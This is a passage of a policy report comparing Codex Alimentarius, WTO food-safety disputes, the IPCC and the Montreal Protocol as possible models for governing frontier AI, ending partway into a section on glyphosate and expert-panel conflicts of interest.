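Under trade law, governments mostly face pressure to loosen food safety limits, because exporters have a reason to challenge limits that keep their goods out, while hardly anyone has a commercial reason to challenge a limit that is too loose. Copying this arrangement for frontier AI would do little about governments that regulate too weakly, although some AI proposals would use trade restrictions to press those governments.

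### The hormones dispute

The first big test concerned hormones that make cattle grow faster. The EU had banned their use and, from 1989, imports of meat from treated animals. JECFA had concluded in the late 1980s that residues of five of the hormones were safe if farmers used them properly. In 1991 the Codex Commission refused to adopt standards based on that conclusion. In July 1995, six months after the SPS Agreement took effect, it adopted them in a secret ballot by 33 votes to 29, with 7 abstentions. The United States and Canada challenged the EU's ban at the WTO the next year.

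The WTO panels that heard the case in 1997 read "based on" in Article 3.1 as meaning much the same as "conform to". A government would have had to match Codex or justify every difference, and Pereira describes the panels as having found international standards binding. In 1998 the Appellate Body, the WTO's court of appeal, reversed this. It held that a measure can be based on parts of a standard without adopting all of it, and that a member can choose a different level of protection from the one implied by Codex. It also held that a country doesn't bear the burden of proof merely because its rule departs from Codex. The complaining country must first make an initial case against the rule.

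The EU still lost. The Appellate Body required a "rational relationship" between a measure and the risk assessment behind it. It read this fairly generously, allowing an assessment to leave the risk unquantified, rely on a minority view among qualified scientists, and consider what happens when farmers misuse a drug. But the EU's studies mostly dealt with whether hormones in general can cause cancer, while the ban was about residues in the meat of treated cattle. The EU also relied on the danger of misuse in its argument but had not properly assessed it.

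Pereira concludes that the ruling makes it "virtually impossible" for a country to set a higher level of protection, and reports that scholars of the Commission describe its standards as binding in practice. That seems too strong, because the Appellate Body objected to a particular gap in the evidence, which a government with good studies of the right question could have filled. Robert Howse, a trade lawyer whom Pereira cites as a dissenter, thinks the rulings improve democratic debate about risk because governments have to investigate before they regulate. But the necessary studies are expensive, so the freedom to depart from Codex is more useful to the EU than to a small country with few toxicologists.

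The EU did not lift the ban. In 1999 the WTO authorised the United States to impose retaliatory tariffs on up to US$116.8 million of European goods a year, and Canada on up to C$11.3 million. The EU commissioned new studies and in 2003 passed a revised law that permanently banned one hormone and provisionally banned five others. It argued that it now complied.

When that argument reached the Appellate Body in 2008, one issue was whether the panel's experts were independent. The panel had taken advice from two scientists who had helped prepare JECFA's evaluations of the hormones. The Appellate Body held that this was unfair to the EU, because the two were in effect judging criticism of their own work. It also rejected the idea that an international standard proves that the evidence is sufficient. But it could not determine whether the new law complied.

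The EU then reached agreements with the United States in 2009 and Canada in 2011. It opened a duty-free quota for beef from cattle raised without the hormones, and the two countries lifted their tariffs. In 2019 the EU reserved most of that quota for American beef. It kept its ban throughout. A large importer was thus able to keep its own rule against Codex and the WTO for decades by bearing the tariffs and then granting the quota.

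### Ractopamine, from 2004 to the vote of 2012

The ractopamine limits that JECFA proposed in 2004 reached Step 8 in 2008 and stayed there for four years. The EU and China, which together produce most of the world's pork, did not allow the drug at home and did not want to import meat from animals raised on it. The United States, Brazil and Canada wanted a standard because it would make those bans easier to challenge, according to Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork*.

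Some of the objections concerned the science. In 2009 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) published a 52-page critique of how JECFA derived the acceptable intake. EFSA argued that six volunteers were too few to establish a safe dose for people with weak hearts. China pointed out that residues are higher in pigs' organs, which many Chinese people eat. The standard diet in the calculation above omits lungs, for example. Both objections raise fair questions about a risk assessment. JECFA considered residue data from China in 2010 and did not change its advice.

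But better data would probably not have settled the matter. Many people in Europe object to giving animals drugs purely to make them grow, partly out of concern for the animals' welfare, and a residue limit doesn't address that objection. In July 2012 the Commission adopted the limits by 69 votes to 67.

Alberto Alemanno, a law professor quoted in *Codex Votes and WTO Law*, asked whether a standard that passed so narrowly should carry as much weight as one that everybody accepted. He acknowledged that legally it does. The European Commission believed that a standard must be universally accepted to apply universally.

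Importers reacted to the vote in different ways. Taiwan had no vote, since it does not belong to FAO or WHO, but it is a member of the WTO and depends heavily on the United States. It allowed ractopamine in imported beef within weeks and in pork from 2021. Russia began to refuse meat that exporters could not show to be free of the drug. The EU and China kept their bans, and the United States did not challenge either ban at the WTO in the decade after the vote. Several of the largest American pork companies stopped using ractopamine, despite the standard, so that they could sell to China.

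### Did legal weight make Codex political?

Critics argue that the SPS Agreement damaged Codex by giving governments a reason to fight over it. When the code was only advice, a government could ignore a standard it disliked. Now it has to block the standard, while exporters have to get it adopted. After the ractopamine vote, Michael Hansen of Consumers International, a federation of consumer groups, said Codex was turning into "another politicized global body" in which trade concerns were trumping science. The US cattle industry's chief veterinarian called the same vote proof that the Commission trusted science over politics.

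The timing of the hormones votes supports the critics, because a proposal that failed in 1991 passed within months of the agreement taking effect. But the 1991 refusal was also political, and it came more than three years before Codex standards had any legal weight. Trade negotiators were already discussing the agreement by then, so governments may have voted with it in mind. The agreement clearly made an existing dispute more consequential, but the votes don't establish that it did more.

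Defenders of Codex reply that contested votes are rare. Food Safety News described the Commission as adopting dozens of standards a year by consensus. After ractopamine, the next major dispute was over zilpaterol, another growth promoter for cattle. By 2022 it had been before Codex for ten years. The EU, the UK, Russia, Saudi Arabia and China opposed limits for it, while the United States, Chile, Uruguay and Zimbabwe supported them, according to Food Safety News' *Codex adopts outbreak guidelines other standards debated* (2023). In November 2022 the Commission voted to advance the limits through Step 5 but refused to change its rules to let them go straight to Step 8, the University of Reading (2022) reported.

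A year later 88 countries voted to adopt them, 49 voted against and 11 abstained. China complained that this was the second time it had witnessed "the failure of Codex" (Food Safety News, *Codex adopts standards on E. coli, remote audits and growth promoter*, 2023). The EU said it would continue to refuse the meat. At the same session the Commission adopted all the other standards and limits before it, including guidelines on *E. coli* and a maximum level for lead in ready-to-eat meals for small children (Leprêtre, 2024).

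This is a good reply, but counting votes leaves out disputes that never reach a vote. The limits for ractopamine spent four years at the last step, and those for bovine somatotropin, a hormone that makes cows give more milk, spent well over a decade there. Some governments presumably don't propose a standard when they expect opposition.

The disputes that did reach a vote, over hormones, ractopamine and zilpaterol, all concerned substances that help farmers produce meat more cheaply but do nothing for the health of the person who eats it. People who see no benefit to themselves are unlikely to accept even a very small risk, so the Commission was in effect voting on how much risk was tolerable and who should bear it. In 1995 it adopted a principle for such cases, under which members who agree on the level of health protection but differ on other considerations can decline to accept a standard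 without blocking it. The principle would have worked better before the SPS Agreement, when members could decline a standard without consequence.

### Industry in the room

Companies can influence a Codex standard through national delegations and through the data. The delegations include industry representatives as well as officials, and Pereira calls these delegations "easy targets for industry capture". He accepts that regulators need the companies' technical knowledge, but thinks a delegation can start to treat the industry's interests as the country's. He proposes that delegations include consumer representatives and that governments publish the names of everyone they send.

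The best-known count of participants comes from *Cracking the Codex* (1993), by the British food campaigners Natalie Avery, Martine Drake and Tim Lang, and is based on the participant lists for meetings from 1989 to 1991. About a quarter of all participants represented industry and about 1 per cent represented public interest groups. The count includes observers as well as national delegations, and it predates the SPS Agreement, which gave companies a stronger reason to attend. It also doesn't measure how much the industry participants influenced decisions, because some of them may have done little more than answer technical questions.

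Observers provide little counterweight. An international group needs members in only three countries to qualify as an observer, and all three can be in the same region. Pereira reports that an independent evaluation found this requirement too weak to ensure that such groups represent an international community.

The source of the data may matter more than the choice of delegates. JMPR assesses studies supplied by whoever requests a limit, as EFSA explains in *Scientific support for preparing an EU position in the 57th session* (2026), and the requester is often the manufacturer. This makes financial sense because public money would otherwise have to pay for testing commercial products, but the experts then depend on research that an interested company designed and paid for. An outside toxicologist can at least buy the pesticide and repeat the test. In the later dispute over the weedkiller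 glyphosate, the main charge against JMPR was that the experts themselves had conflicts of interest.

### How far national laws follow Codex

Since the Commission dropped its acceptance procedure in 2005, governments have not had to tell it which standards they use. FAO's *Understanding international harmonization of pesticide maximum residue limits with Codex standards* (2020), the most detailed measurement of uptake for a single food, compares 82 Codex pesticide limits for rice with the rules in 19 large rice-producing and rice-trading economies. Where an economy had no limit of its own, the study used the rule that the economy's inspectors would apply instead, such as the Codex limit or a very low default.

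| Economy | Same as Codex | Looser | Stricter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bangladesh | 82 | 0 | 0 |
| Thailand | 80 | 0 | 2 |
| Brazil | 55 | 11 | 16 |
| China | 36 | 8 | 38 |
| India | 17 | 7 | 58 |
| Japan | 17 | 5 | 60 |
| Australia | 15 | 14 | 53 |
| European Union | 14 | 4 | 64 |
| United States | 12 | 16 | 54 |

The United States matched only 12 of the 82 limits, though it had been among the strongest advocates of Codex standards on growth promoters. Wealthy economies with their own regulators mostly use Codex as one reference among several. Many developing countries copy its limits or fall back on them when they have none of their own. FAO links this to their limited capacity to assess pesticides.

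Most of the strictness in the table comes from an automatic default, not from a decision that the Codex limits were unsafe. The EU had no limit of its own for 63 of the 82 combinations, so its default of 0.01 milligrams per kilogram applied. Some of these gaps exist because the EU regulates rice in husked form, while Codex has separate limits for unhusked, husked and polished rice. For exporters, the effect is much the same as a deliberate ban. They can apply for a specific limit, but FAO found that an application can take from a few months to six years, and producers in poor countries often lack the money or expertise to make one. FAO also compared the countries' risk assessments and found that many of the differences had little effect on the overall conclusion about safety.

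The figures probably understate Codex's general influence, since FAO chose rice partly because an earlier study had found low agreement there. FAO's study also compares only the numerical limits, so it doesn't show whether a matching limit was copied from Codex or arrived at separately.

Even a government that wants to use Codex limits can choose which ones to adopt. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) does its own risk assessment of each new limit. According to HSE's *Codex MRLs*, the agency adopts a Codex limit only if the existing British limit is lower and it finds no health concern for British consumers, so adoption can only loosen British limits. EU law requires regulators to consider Codex limits while maintaining the EU's high level of protection.

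A 2024 survey answered by 134 Codex members is consistent with the rice study. More than 80 per cent of respondents in both richer and poorer countries said Codex texts mostly or completely met their main needs, according to Food Safety News' *Codex survey shows overall support but areas to improve* (2025). Poorer countries used the texts more, while richer ones used them selectively, often as a secondary reference, and were less satisfied with how long the texts took to produce. Members named the texts' voluntary status and a lack of local capacity among the barriers to uptake.

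This pattern is discouraging for frontier AI. The governments that follow Codex most closely are those least able to develop standards themselves, and the countries that host the leading AI developers are unlikely to be in that position.

### Codex in 2025 and 2026

The system's main practical weakness is that its scientific work depends on scarce money and people. FAO's rice study reported that requests to JMPR far exceeded its capacity. In 2025 the pesticide committee sent about two hundred new limits to the Commission for adoption and discussed how to relieve the pressure on JMPR, according to the National Law Review's *Codex Alimentarius* (2025). WHO was making large budget cuts that year but assured members that Codex remained a priority. Its scientific advice on food still relied heavily on voluntary contributions.

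The United States completed its withdrawal from WHO on 22 January 2026. The CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) lists among the reasons WHO's failure to show independence from its member states' political influence. Neal Fortin, a food law specialist who openly criticized the decision, warned when it was announced that withdrawal could remove American scientists from JECFA and give the EU, Russia and China more influence over standards (*What a U.S. withdrawal from the WHO means for its participation*). He thought it unclear whether the country would stay in the Commission.

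The United States has stayed in the Commission, at least for now, and evidently still thinks the standards are worth influencing. Two weeks after it withdrew from one of the Commission's two parent agencies, a notice in the Federal Register (2026) invited the public to a meeting on the American position for the next session of the veterinary drugs committee.

About 600 delegates from 119 countries attended the Commission's session in Geneva in July 2026, according to *Codex Alimentarius*, by the law firm Keller and Heckman. The United States took part and recorded reservations about a new standard for vanilla. Russia and Kazakhstan recorded reservations about some veterinary drug limits, but nobody forced a vote on a standard. Delegates held only one secret ballot, to choose the host country for the fish committee, and Spain beat South Korea.

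One of the longest arguments was about foods made with new technologies. The EU proposed common principles for assessing their risks, and other members replied that the existing principles might be enough or that new ones could become trade barriers. The Commission declined to start the work and instead asked a group led by the EU, with the United States among the co-chairs, to find out whether the existing principles left a gap and to report back in 2027.

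## Climate and ozone science since 1987: assessment with and without a link to binding rules

ICRP and Codex publish numbers that a government can copy into its laws. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses research on climate change and leaves all decisions about emissions to governments. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, also depends on scientific assessments, but its members can use them to tighten binding limits within months. The two arrangements began at almost the same time and deal with gases that do harm far from where people release them, so comparing them gives some idea of how much an assessment can achieve by itself and what it takes to connect it to binding rules.

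### How the IPCC writes a report

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988. It has 195 member governments and does no research of its own. For each assessment, hundreds of scientists volunteer to review thousands of published papers, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026). The IPCC has completed six assessments since 1990. Separate working groups cover the physical science, the impacts of climate change, and ways to reduce emissions (mitigation).

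Hughes, in *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel*, explains that the IPCC's mandate originally included making recommendations and identifying possible elements of a climate treaty. In 1990 the UN gave the treaty work to a separate committee, which negotiated the 1992 UN climate convention. Since then the IPCC has aimed to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. For example, its 2018 special report found that limiting warming to 1.5°C would mean cutting net carbon dioxide emissions by about 45 per cent between 2010 and 2030, but it did not recommend that governments adopt the 1.5°C goal or a way to divide the cut among them. The IPCC's guidelines for counting emissions come closest to being a standard, but they cover how a country measures its emissions, not how much it may emit.

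The procedure, which the IPCC (2018) sets out in its rules, alternates between governments and scientists:

1. Experts and officials draft an outline at a scoping meeting. Governments then decide whether to go ahead, and agree the outline, schedule and budget.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. The Bureau, a group of about 40 experts whom the governments elect, selects them.
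3. The authors write a first draft, and outside experts normally have eight weeks to review it.
4. Experts and governments review a second draft together.
5. The authors prepare a final draft, and governments comment on its Summary for Policymakers.
6. Governments approve the summary line by line and accept the full report as a whole.

IPCC authors have to answer review comments in writing, and the IPCC publishes the drafts, comments and answers once the report is final, so anyone can check how the authors dealt with an objection. Each chapter also has two to four review editors, who help keep the assessment balanced and can't be authors or reviewers of the same material.

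Governments have much less control over the full report than over the summary. When they accept a report, they agree that it is comprehensive, objective and balanced, but they don't negotiate its wording. After that, the authors can make only minor edits and changes needed to keep the chapters consistent with the summary. But the full report can run to thousands of pages, and the summary is the part that reaches ministers and journalists.

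### What happens in an approval session

Governments usually take a week to approve an IPCC summary, or two weeks online. In *Governmental Approval*, De Pryck describes how they approve each sentence, based on her observation of IPCC sessions between 2014 and 2022. If no delegation objects, the sentence passes. If a few object, they discuss it with the authors in an informal "huddle" at the back of the room or in a corridor. If many object, it goes to a contact group led by two government delegates, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and this can take days. If delegations still disagree, the IPCC can record the disagreement in a footnote or in the minutes, or the governments can agree to delete the sentence.

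The authors are present throughout, and De Pryck reports that governments can't change a statement without the authors' consent unless they are willing to expose the IPCC to severe criticism. John Broome, a philosopher who worked on the 2014 reports, recalled that delegates nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice but became more cooperative after the authors threatened to resign.

According to the IPCC (2024), the authors' participation ensures that any change to the summary is consistent with the underlying report. This protects well against false statements but much less against omissions, because a summary can leave out a true and important finding and still be consistent with the report.

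The best-known omissions are from the 2014 summary on mitigation. The authors had included a graph of emissions by country income group, which showed rapid growth in upper-middle-income countries such as China. The 1992 convention divides countries into developed and developing, and puts heavier duties on the developed ones. Governments were then negotiating the Paris Agreement, and they removed the graph because several did not want the IPCC to suggest a different division. They also fought over a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier emissions treaty, had worked. Robert Stavins, an economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, wrote to the heads of his working group that governments had deleted almost three-quarters of that part of the summary. Authors complained that policymakers were now writing a summary that was meant to inform them.

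The governments had a reasonable argument about the graph, though. Grouping countries by income makes one set look responsible for the problem, while grouping them by emissions per person or by total emissions since 1850 points to others. All of these groupings are accurate, so choosing between them is partly a political decision. Three of the report's other authors made a similar point in the journal *Science*. The income data also stayed in the full report, so the governments made the finding less prominent without suppressing it. The cuts to the text on cooperation are harder to defend, since they removed most of the explanation and examples as well as the contentious claims.

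Governments also influence a report before authors write it. De Pryck notes that oil-producing countries have opposed the term "fossil fuel" in outlines. During the reviews, authors learn which statements governments regard as unacceptable, and some may soften the text in advance. Studies of the approval sessions probably miss some of the governments' influence, because nobody can count the sentences that authors decided not to write. However, De Pryck finds that most government comments make the summary clearer, and that some make overly theoretical statements more realistic.

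Business and environmental groups could also once speak during line-by-line approval. In 1995 other participants saw members of the Global Climate Coalition, an American industry group, working with the Saudi and Kuwaiti delegations in ways that seemed to delay the session. Hughes reports that the IPCC then limited these groups' right to speak. Governments can still argue a company's case, however. An AI panel with the same procedure would have the same problem, because the states that host leading developers would help approve its summary of the risks.

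### Does the IPCC understate risk?

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?*, compared earlier projections with what happened. They argued that scientists, and IPCC assessments in particular, had tended to underestimate several effects of warming, and they attributed this mainly to scientific norms such as restraint and scepticism. Scientists lose more credibility by predicting a disaster that doesn't happen than by making a forecast that turns out too mild.

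In 2007 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, but it left out any future acceleration in ice-sheet flow because the models of the time could not represent it well. The report disclosed the omission, but many readers took 59 centimetres as the upper limit. The next assessment included an estimate of the missing effect and gave a range of 26 to 82 centimetres for a similar period. *Comparing climate projections to observations up to 2011* (Rahmstorf, Foster and Cazenave, 2012) found that the sea was rising by about 3.2 millimetres a year, compared with an IPCC best estimate of 2.0.

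The same comparison found that global temperature had closely followed the IPCC's projections, so the evidence doesn't support a general claim that the IPCC is too mild. In at least one famous error, the IPCC overstated a danger. Its 2007 report said that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, and the resulting embarrassment helped prompt an outside review in 2010. The IPCC adopted most of the review's recommendations.

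Scientists, not governments, chose to leave what they could not model out of the sea-level figures, so a panel free of government editing would probably have made the same choice. Some of the most serious risks from frontier AI would come from capabilities that nobody has yet measured. A panel that reports only what its members can agree on and quantify will tend to leave such risks out of its headline figures, even if it has complete editorial freedom.

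### The case for letting governments approve the words

Approval is slow and produces some vague sentences, but its defenders think it is why governments take the reports seriously. Officials who have commented on two drafts and spent a week arguing over the summary can't easily claim later that someone else's scientists invented the findings. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told a UN summit in 2009 that governments had "full ownership" of the contents. Hughes adds that the review spreads knowledge, since ministries have to study the evidence before commenting. Michael Oppenheimer, a long-time IPCC author, credits the panel with winning the trust of all governments and so letting them negotiate on the basis of the science (quoted in Harvey and Schonhardt 2026, *The IPCC said humans cause climate change*).

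De Pryck describes a general expectation that governments will not question statements from approved IPCC summaries in other international talks, and campaigners now cite the summaries as evidence in lawsuits. But approval doesn't oblige a government to do anything. In 2018 the United States joined in approving the summary on 1.5°C of warming, then had the minutes record that this was not an endorsement of all its findings. Two months later, at the UN climate talks, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a text that would have "welcomed" the report.

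Even so, these governments argued at the talks about a verb rather than disputing the findings line by line, which suggests that approval had narrowed what they could plausibly object to. An AI panel might gain a similar benefit if the United States and China had both approved a statement about what current models can do, but requiring their approval would also let either of them keep a sentence out.

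### The Montreal Protocol: assessments that lead to limits

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, spray cans, foams and industrial cleaning. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that they would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. British researchers reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs had caused that loss. The original limits, a compromise, required developed countries to halve their production and consumption of CFCs by the late 1990s and stop increasing their use of halons, a related group of chemicals used in fire extinguishers.

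The negotiators expected the science to change and made the limits easy to revise. Under Article 6, the parties must review the controls at least every four years, using reports from expert panels, of which there are now three. The Scientific Assessment Panel studies the ozone layer, and the Environmental Effects Assessment Panel covers the consequences for health and ecosystems. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel works out where a chemical can be replaced, how soon and at what cost. Many members of its technical committees are engineers from companies that make or use the chemicals or their substitutes.

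Governments decide what these panels study, but the experts settle the wording of their reports without line-by-line government approval. These experts have more editorial freedom than IPCC authors, although their findings can lead to binding rules much sooner.

Article 2(9) provides the link. It lets the parties "adjust" the limits on chemicals that the treaty already covers, in four steps:

1. The panels report, and the parties assess the existing controls on that basis.
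2. A party proposes a tighter limit, and the secretariat sends the proposal to all the others at least six months before they meet.
3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they can't, a two-thirds majority can adopt the change, provided that it includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the rest.
4. The new limit normally binds every party six months after formal notice of the decision, including any that voted against it. No parliament has to ratify it.

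The parties soon used this procedure to tighten the original limits.

| Meeting | CFCs in developed countries | Halons in developed countries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Montreal, 1987 | Halve by the late 1990s | Freeze from 1992 |
| London, 1990 | End by 2000 | End by 2000, with some exemptions |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | End by 1996 | End by 1994 |

Developing countries had about ten more years to make the change. The parties have relied on consensus, but the possibility of a vote gives a reluctant government a reason to settle.

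Adding a new chemical requires an amendment rather than an adjustment, and an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. The London meeting adopted both kinds of change in June 1990. The adjustments took effect for every party in March 1991, while the amendment came into force in August 1992, and only for the countries that had ratified it by then. In 2016, the parties adopted an amendment adding hydrofluorocarbons, which are harmless to ozone but strongly warm the climate. The US Senate did not consent to that amendment until 2022.

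The Protocol resembles a law with a dynamic reference, because a state that joins accepts limits that may become stricter later and gives up its individual veto over them. But the other governments make that decision, and the scientific panels have no power to set a limit. This division of labour seems better than ICRP's for choices about acceptable cost and risk, and it keeps politics out of the assessments more effectively than the IPCC's procedure does.

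### Why the link worked, and how much of it carries over to AI

CFCs turned out to be replaceable. Companies didn't have a substitute ready for every use in 1987, but the prospect of limits gave them a reason to develop the missing ones, and the technology panel kept the parties informed of their progress. Once a company knew that CFCs would be phased out, its engineers had little reason to insist that no alternative existed, and rivals on the same committee could contradict the company if it exaggerated the difficulty. Fire-protection specialists concluded that careful management of existing halon stocks could cover critical needs, which helped the parties bring forward the end of halon production to 1994.

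Including industry engineers was less risky than it sounds because the parties asked the engineers' panel how quickly users could give up a chemical and had a separate panel of scientists assess the damage to the ozone layer. An AI body could similarly ask developers' engineers which safeguards are feasible and have other people judge how dangerous the models are.

The industry was also small, with a few chemical companies making nearly all the world's CFCs. The largest, DuPont, had about a quarter of the market. Producers that expected to sell the substitutes could gain from a ban, and American companies preferred an international limit to a national one that would not bind their foreign competitors.

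Trade rules gave countries a reason to join the Montreal Protocol. From 1990 its parties stopped importing CFCs from non-parties, and they later stopped exporting CFCs to them and restricted trade in products containing CFCs. A country that wanted to make refrigerators for export was better off joining. In 1990 the parties also set up a fund that gave developing countries money to switch away from CFCs. Every UN member state eventually joined.

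Outside scientists could also partly check compliance, because CFCs mix through the whole atmosphere and can be measured without a producer's permission. In 2018 researchers reported that CFC-11 emissions had been rising for several years even though declared production was near zero. Researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions then fell sharply.

The link between assessment and binding rules worked less well where substitutes were poor. Some American fruit and vegetable growers depended on methyl bromide, a soil fumigant, and the United States asked for large exemptions from the phase-out. The parties to the Montreal Protocol held a special meeting in 2004 to settle the dispute. A US appeals court later declined to treat the parties' decisions on such exemptions as enforceable American law.

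Frontier AI shares some of these conditions:

- **Few producers.** Only a small number of developers can train the most capable models. But copying a released model costs almost nothing, while every tonne of CFCs had to come from a factory.
- **Control over trade.** Training depends on advanced chips from a few suppliers, so governments could deny them to countries that stay outside an agreement. The countries that control the supply would have to want the agreement themselves.
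- **Substitutes.** There is no general substitute for a highly capable model that provides the same benefits without the dangers. Safeguards can sometimes remove a specific danger at little cost, such as help with making weapons, and those are probably the best candidates for an adjustable limit.
- **Outside measurement.** Nobody can detect a dangerous capability in a developer's unreleased model by sampling the air.

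The last difference is probably the hardest to overcome, but the parties to the ozone treaty also disagreed less about what they were trying to prevent. Once they accepted that CFCs destroyed ozone, eliminating nearly all uses of them was an obvious goal, whereas few governments want to eliminate highly capable AI.

### The United States leaves the IPCC

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to withdraw from 66 international organisations and agreements. The order, *Withdrawing the United States from International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (White House, 2026), lists both the IPCC and the UN climate convention. The IPCC has no formal exit procedure, since any member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization can take part. A government withdraws by ceasing to attend meetings, nominate authors and contribute funds, and the United States had already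 stopped doing all three in 2025. It missed the Hangzhou session that opened in February, which Carbon Brief's *Q&A* describes as its first absence since the IPCC's founding. A later administration could return by sending a delegation.

American scientists are still writing the reports. After the government declined to nominate anyone for the seventh assessment, a new alliance of universities nominated 282 people. Harvey and Schonhardt report that 63 became authors, while Carbon Brief counts 55 with US affiliations across the three main reports. The alliance and several charities have raised money for their travel, which the State Department used to cover. The main loss is among federal scientists, because far fewer of them volunteered. NASA ended its contract for the unit that supports the mitigation group. Kate Calvin, the group's American co-chair, lost her post as NASA's chief scientist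 but was still presenting the group's work in March 2026.

US funding is harder to replace. The United States has provided about 30 per cent of all voluntary contributions in the IPCC's history, roughly $67 million. It gave about $1.8 million in 2024 and nothing in 2025. Germany, the next-largest donor in 2024, gave $383,000 that year. Other governments raised their contributions when the first Trump administration cut funding in 2017. This time the IPCC was already spending more than it received, and at the March 2026 session in Bangkok the secretariat projected that the IPCC's trust fund would run out by 2028.

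Unless American officials return, they will have no say over the wording of the next summaries when governments approve them. Their absence removes a delegation that sometimes pressed for more emphasis on uncertainty, but the world's second-largest emitter will not have agreed to the text. The main benefit of the approval procedure is that governments can't easily disown the result, and that benefit will not apply to the United States.

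The departure has not made it easier for the remaining governments to agree. Since January 2024 governments have been arguing about when to publish the three main reports of the seventh assessment. Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three in 2028, in time for the second "global stocktake", a formal review of progress under the Paris Agreement. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted that schedule. Their reasons include scientific rigour, the burden of reviews and wider participation (Basu, 2026, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*).

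Some of these concerns are genuine. Small delegations struggle to review several long reports at once, and the authors began work only in 2025. But governments that want to avoid new findings at the stocktake also have an interest in a later date.

Governments met in Addis Ababa in October 2026 and failed for the sixth time to agree on a schedule for the IPCC's reports (Carbon Brief, *Q&A*, 2026). They also failed to agree on a budget. By then they had narrowed the schedule to four options, set out in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026). Two would deliver all three reports by October 2028, before the stocktake concludes late that year, and the other two would push at least one report into 2029. Under all four, only the physical science report would be ready before the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028.

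In November, scientists working on the reports published an open letter about the funding and the delays (Berwyn 2026, *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit*). Approving a budget had become urgent because without one the secretariat is not allowed to spend even the money it has. Governments met again online in early December. More than 30 African countries had warned that poor electricity and internet connections would make it hard to take part, and fewer than 10 managed to, a negotiator from Chad told Carbon Brief (*Q&A*, 2026).

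Early on 4 December the governments agreed on a partial budget for 2027, and the IPCC announced that it could continue work on all its planned reports. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, called the announcement "optimistic" and even "misleading", because the work would continue under very difficult conditions.

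The governments postponed the decision on the schedule until their March 2027 meeting in Singapore. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, had warned that publishing all three reports by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026. The governments that wanted a later date have therefore probably got one, without changing the scientific content.

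## Conflicts of interest on expert panels since 2009

Governments that want to change an IPCC summary have to argue for the change in front of other delegations. A conflict of interest, meaning a financial, professional or personal stake that could bias an expert's judgement, is harder to see, and even the expert may not notice its effect. The IPCC had no conflict-of-interest rules for its authors for its first two decades. It adopted some after an outside review of a mistake, although the mistake apparently had nothing to do with money.

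### From a glacier error to a conflict policy

The IPCC's mistaken claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035 became widely known in the winter of 2009–10. The panel had taken it from a report by the conservation group WWF. In March 2010 the UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to examine the panel's procedures.

The result, the InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010), traced the sentence through the IPCC's review records. Six experts read the first draft of the section without criticising it. On the second draft, one reviewer noticed that the next sentence contradicted the claim by putting the ice remaining in 2035 at 100,000 square kilometres. Another supplied references suggesting that some glaciers in the western Himalaya were growing. The authors later recorded that they had missed the first comment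 and could not obtain the references in the second. The review editors, whose job was to catch such failures, didn't insist on an answer.

The council took up conflicts of interest because critics had objected that the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, advised energy companies and sat on their boards. According to Lincoln Daily News (2010), he replied that he had been cleared and had given away the money. The council did not investigate the charge, but it found that the IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy for its leaders or authors and recommended a rigorous one. Other assessments were not much stricter. Members of some ozone panels were supposed to avoid conflicts under a code of conduct, but they didn't have to fill in disclosure forms.

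The IPCC approved its policy in 2011. The current version, which the IPCC (2024) last amended in Sofia, covers the panel's elected leaders, authors, review editors and technical staff. It works as follows:

- Before starting work, each person fills in a form on employment, consulting, research funding, investments, patents, paid testimony and outside posts, and updates it every year.
- Only current interests count. A pending job application is a current interest, but the chance of applying for a job later is not.
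- A strong opinion is a bias, not a conflict, and the IPCC handles it by putting people with different views on the same team.
- Someone with a conflict can sell the investment or step out of the relevant discussions. If neither resolves the conflict, that person can't take part.
- In exceptional cases an author with an unresolved conflict may stay because of a "unique contribution". The IPCC must then publish the conflict and its reasons.

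Otherwise the forms are confidential, and the secretariat destroys them five years after the assessment cycle ends. A committee of the IPCC's own elected executives and two legal experts from its parent agencies judges the leaders' forms, though members can't judge their own cases. According to the IPCC (2018), the committee reviewed all 45 forms from the elected leaders in March 2013 and found no conflict. Some committee members had earlier worried about how little information the forms contained. Outsiders can't tell whether the leaders had no conflicts or didn't report them.

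The policy also does not cover the government delegates who approve the summary, so an official whose ministry runs an oil company does not have to declare that, even though an author has to declare shares in one.

### Glyphosate: one chemical, two panels

Glyphosate, the active ingredient in Monsanto's Roundup, is the world's most widely used weedkiller. Within fourteen months, two expert groups linked to WHO published conclusions about it that seemed to contradict each other. The groups were the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), which is WHO's cancer agency, and JMPR, the panel that proposes pesticide limits for the food code. JMPR held a special session in Geneva in May 2016, and its report appeared as FAO/WHO's *Pesticide residues in food 2016* (2016).

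| | IARC, March 2015 | JMPR, May 2016 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question | Can glyphosate cause cancer in people at some level of exposure? | Is it likely to do so at the levels found in food? |
| Evidence | Studies that anyone can obtain | Those studies and unpublished company reports |
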